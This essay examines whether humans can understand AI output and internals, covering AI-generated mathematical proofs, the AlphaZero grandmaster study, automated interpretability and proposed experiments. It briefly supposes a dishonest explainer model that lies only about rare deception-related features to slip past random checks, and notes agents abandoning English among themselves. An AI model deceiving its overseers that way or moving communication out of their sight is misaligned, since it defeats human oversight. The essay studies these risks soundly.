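In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and they fall into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

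OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors within 24 hours (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), none of the three had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and worries mainly about those that no computer has checked.

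A correct proof may still be impossible to follow. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He told her he would have binned it if he had received it as a journal editor. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, says that one of OpenAI's proofs removed some technical difficulties from the work of the number theorist Dongryul Kim. But nobody had yet verified the proof, and Kim didn't know whether anyone understood it.

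A computer may also check a different argument from the one people read. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but someone who mastered the paper would have understood an argument the computer had not checked.

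The longest of these proofs concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, containing some 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. He also had a version in ordinary prose, but it passed 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it. A mathematician who read 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish it.

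Within two days, Lean's own checker and four independently written ones had accepted the proof. A few slower checks were still running, and none had rejected it. The maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library said they had "full confidence" that it was correct. Yet Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered large parts of the argument, and Maier writes that nobody can currently explain it from beginning to end.

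People can have this confidence because a checker is far simpler than the system that found the proof. Lean relies on a small core program that applies fixed logical rules, and programmers can read it, rewrite it in another language and compare the results. People still have to check that the final statement matches the Riemann hypothesis, but this involves only a few definitions, which volunteers read by hand. As with Hillis's sorting networks, people have a proof without understanding why it works.

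Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London told the Financial Times that mathematics was never only about proving results, and that it matters to know why something is true. That understanding may come later, since Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument enormously. He can already say that it adapts a known method for a related problem, with a decisive step that he credits to Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are also checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Masullo's draft is nearly 280 times shorter than Alpöge's prose version. If it is correct, the length of the first proof would be a poor measure of how hard the theorem is to understand.

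All this is about understanding an AI system's results, which is different from understanding the system. A mathematician who understood all 722 manuscripts still wouldn't know how the model found the results in them.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Researchers have looked inside a network to try to teach people some of what it has learned. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself until it was stronger than any human. They wanted to find concepts that AlphaZero used and people didn't, and to see whether the best players could learn them.

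The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was 75 Elo points better, so its choices there probably depended on something it had learned late in training. For each position, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for candidate concepts, which were patterns of activity that involved as few units as possible and were at least as strong at every step of the preferred line as in the worse ones. For plans that prevent something, they looked for patterns that were no stronger at any step of the preferred line than in the worse ones.

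Many candidates were already familiar or applied to only one position. To remove them, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the right move in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the same version on random positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

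For the remaining candidates, the researchers tested whether they could rebuild each pattern more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than on human games, using 17,184 positions of each kind. This test removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates after both stages.

Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to solve puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred play in the same puzzles, then tried new puzzles. The researchers had no words for the concepts, so they did not describe them to the players.

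In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted the opponent to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back. The pawn's advance weakened the opposing king's defence and made a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later. The grandmaster, who called AlphaZero's move "clever", had solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and solved two of four afterwards.

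The four players' overall scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. These gains are imprecise because each player faced only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the largest gain was five puzzles and the smallest was one. Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it.

The study had no control group of grandmasters who practised on unrelated positions for the same length of time, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last stage. The teaching also failed at times. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed the move in a later puzzle on the same concept. Schut and colleagues counted only AlphaZero's own choice as correct, and several times a player mentioned that move but rejected it, perhaps out of habit. They suggest that AlphaZero differs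 from people mainly in the weight it gives to familiar ideas. For example, it puts less weight on keeping its pieces and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other.

The experiment is modest evidence against Yampolskiy's claim that some machine concepts are beyond any human, because the grandmasters seemed to learn concepts that were new to them. But the researchers had selected concepts that another network could learn from examples, and players who were already close to the limit of human ability, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's skill is teachable. The grandmasters also learned to use the concepts without learning how the network computes them.

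### Explanations written by other models

A language model may have millions of features, far too many for people to label by hand. In automated interpretability, a second model does the labeling. It reads passages in which a feature was active, with a number at each word showing how active the feature was there, and proposes what the feature stands for.

OpenAI published a method for scoring such explanations in 2023. Another copy of the explaining model receives only the explanation and a passage, and predicts how active the feature will be at each word. The score depends on the correlation between the predicted and real activity, so a perfect explanation scores 1. Suppose a feature's activity at the five words "Bring umbrellas, rain and snow" is 0, 0, 9, 0, 7. From the explanation "things that fall from the sky", a model might predict 0, 0, 8, 0, 8, which gives a correlation of 0.99. From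 "wet weather", it might predict 0, 8, 8, 0, 8, which gives 0.66.

With this method, GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. Only just over 1,000 of them scored 0.8 or more. Later that year, Jing Huang and colleagues tested some of the highest-scoring explanations more strictly. They found many mistakes about when the neurons were active, and little evidence that the neurons affected the model's behaviour as the explanations implied.

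Researchers have since improved both the explanations and the way they are scored. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo, Nora Belrose and colleagues reduced the computation needed for scoring by asking a model only whether a feature would be active in a passage, which let them handle millions of features. They also scored some explanations by what happened when they changed a feature's activity, which tests what the feature does as well as when it is active. Also in 2025, Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to describe their own features and found that a model usually did this better than a different model did, even a more capable one. In 2026, Barez and colleagues included automation and models that interpret themselves among six research directions.

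Automated systems can also carry out whole investigations. In 2025 Anthropic had an AI agent look for a flaw that staff had trained into a model, a task the company's human teams had done earlier. The agent succeeded in 13% of its attempts, and the rate rose to 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many agents working in parallel. Such agents are useful, but it would be unwise to rely on them alone.

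### Whether people can trust the explainer

If people can't understand a model, asking another model they don't understand to explain it seems unlikely to help, because the explanation might be wrong in ways they can't detect. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds was false.

The usual reply is that people don't have to trust the explainer, because they can test its explanations. For example, researchers rejected Haiku's account of its calculation after tracing the calculation itself. People can place some trust in an explanation that correctly predicts new cases, whoever or whatever wrote it. Similarly, they accept mathematical proofs checked in Lean regardless of their source.

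The comparison with Lean is only partly fair. A Lean checker examines every step and is simple enough for people to inspect. When one language model scores explanations written by another, people understand neither model, and the two may make the same mistakes. People can compare the predictions with the recorded activity themselves, but only for a sample. If 300 randomly chosen explanations all turned out to be correct, people could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the rest were wrong. For a model with 30 million features, almost 300,000 explanations could still be wrong.

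Random checks are also a poor way to find rare features. If ten of the 30 million features related to deceiving the user, a random sample of 3,000 would have only about one chance in 1,000 of including any of them. A dishonest explainer could describe everything else correctly and lie about those ten. To catch it, people would need to devise tests aimed at dangerous behaviour without the explainer's help.

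Success in such tests also doesn't guarantee that people understand anything. A 10,000-page explanation might let another model predict a feature's activity perfectly without helping a person predict it at all. People would then know that the explanation was good, just as they know that Alpöge's proof is correct.

### Science that people cannot follow

The computational biologist Matthew Carter expects this situation to become common. In *The Legibility Problem*, an essay published by Asimov Press in 2026, he warns that AI systems may produce scientific knowledge in concepts that don't correspond to human ones, and in forms suited to other AI systems. He distinguishes the problem of understanding a network's internal workings from his own concern, which is whether people will understand its output.

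Carter's main example is chess. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers, so for a time a person and a machine together were stronger than either alone. After AlphaZero, he writes, a human partner added nothing. He thinks science is entering a similar, brief period of partnership. Communities of AI systems might then develop their own conventions. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026, some agents had already stopped using English with one another.

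The chess example also supports a more hopeful view, because a person who can't improve a machine's play may still learn from it. Carter himself notes that today's top grandmasters are stronger than any before them because they study with chess programs. Schut's experiment was an attempt to make such learning deliberate. Learning from a machine may be harder in science, because a scientific revolution can replace the concepts people use to describe the world, while the rules of chess stay fixed.

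He fears most that useful discoveries will be lost in a mass of output that no human institution can read. His claim that people can't use what they can't interpret is too strong. He himself mentions metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors have prescribed for decades without a full explanation of how it works. He points out that it came from a long series of human experiments, but doctors could also test a drug designed by an AI system in an ordinary trial. They might need to understand such drugs to choose which of 10,000 to test first, or to guess which patients a drug would harm.

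Carter doesn't want research to slow down. He proposes new archives for findings made by AI, and systems built to explain discoveries instead of making them. These systems would raise the same doubts as any other explainer, and people would have to test them in the same ways.

### When systems help to design their successors

AI systems now do some of the work of AI developers. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people supervised the work that counted as led by Claude. Outsiders can't easily check what "led" means in a particular case, but such a large increase in six months is probably not just a result of how the work was rated.

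When an AI system helps design its successor, it becomes less clear who the designers are. Even if the predecessor counts as one, it may not understand the successor any better than humans do. An AI system that runs experiments on training methods is in much the same position as a human researcher, and may know the methods very well without knowing what the resulting weights do. Hayek also argued that a system can fully explain only systems less complex than itself, and the successor will usually be more complex than its predecessor. A new model could more plausibly explain an older one, but this would always leave the newest model unexplained.

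Human designers might even come to understand less than they do now. If AI systems invented new training methods faster than people could study them, people would no longer understand even how the systems are trained. Designers could prevent this by refusing to use a method until someone could explain it, but a company that did so might fall behind its competitors.

### Testing whether people predict better

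Whether explanations made by AI extend human understanding has to be tested in experiments on people. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran one in 2020, though with much simpler explanations. They asked people to predict a model's answers before and after seeing explanations of its earlier answers. Most of the methods gave no clear improvement, and people's ratings of an explanation did not indicate how much it helped them. Researchers therefore can't settle the question by asking users whether they feel they understand.

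A better version of the grandmaster experiment would divide people at random into three groups. The first would receive AI-written explanations of a model, the second would receive equally plausible explanations of a different model, and the third would spend the same time looking at examples of the first model's behaviour. Everyone would then predict what the first model would do in new situations, including some where common sense gives the wrong answer. The researchers would need about 80 independent answers from each group to have a good chance of detecting an improvement like the grandmasters', from 25% to 46%.

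Researchers should run the test once with an AI assistant present and once without it. If people did well only with the assistant, the assistant might have made the predictions for them. If they also did well without it, they would have learned something about the model that they could use themselves. Researchers could also give the explanations to a team and divide the questions among its members, to find out whether a group can understand a model that no single member understands.

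Finally, the researchers would have to repeat all this with more capable models. Dyson would probably be wrong about assisted people if the advantage from good explanations stayed large and came to cover most of what a model could do. He would have a strong case if that advantage shrank towards zero as the models improved, while other AI systems given the same explanations still predicted correctly.
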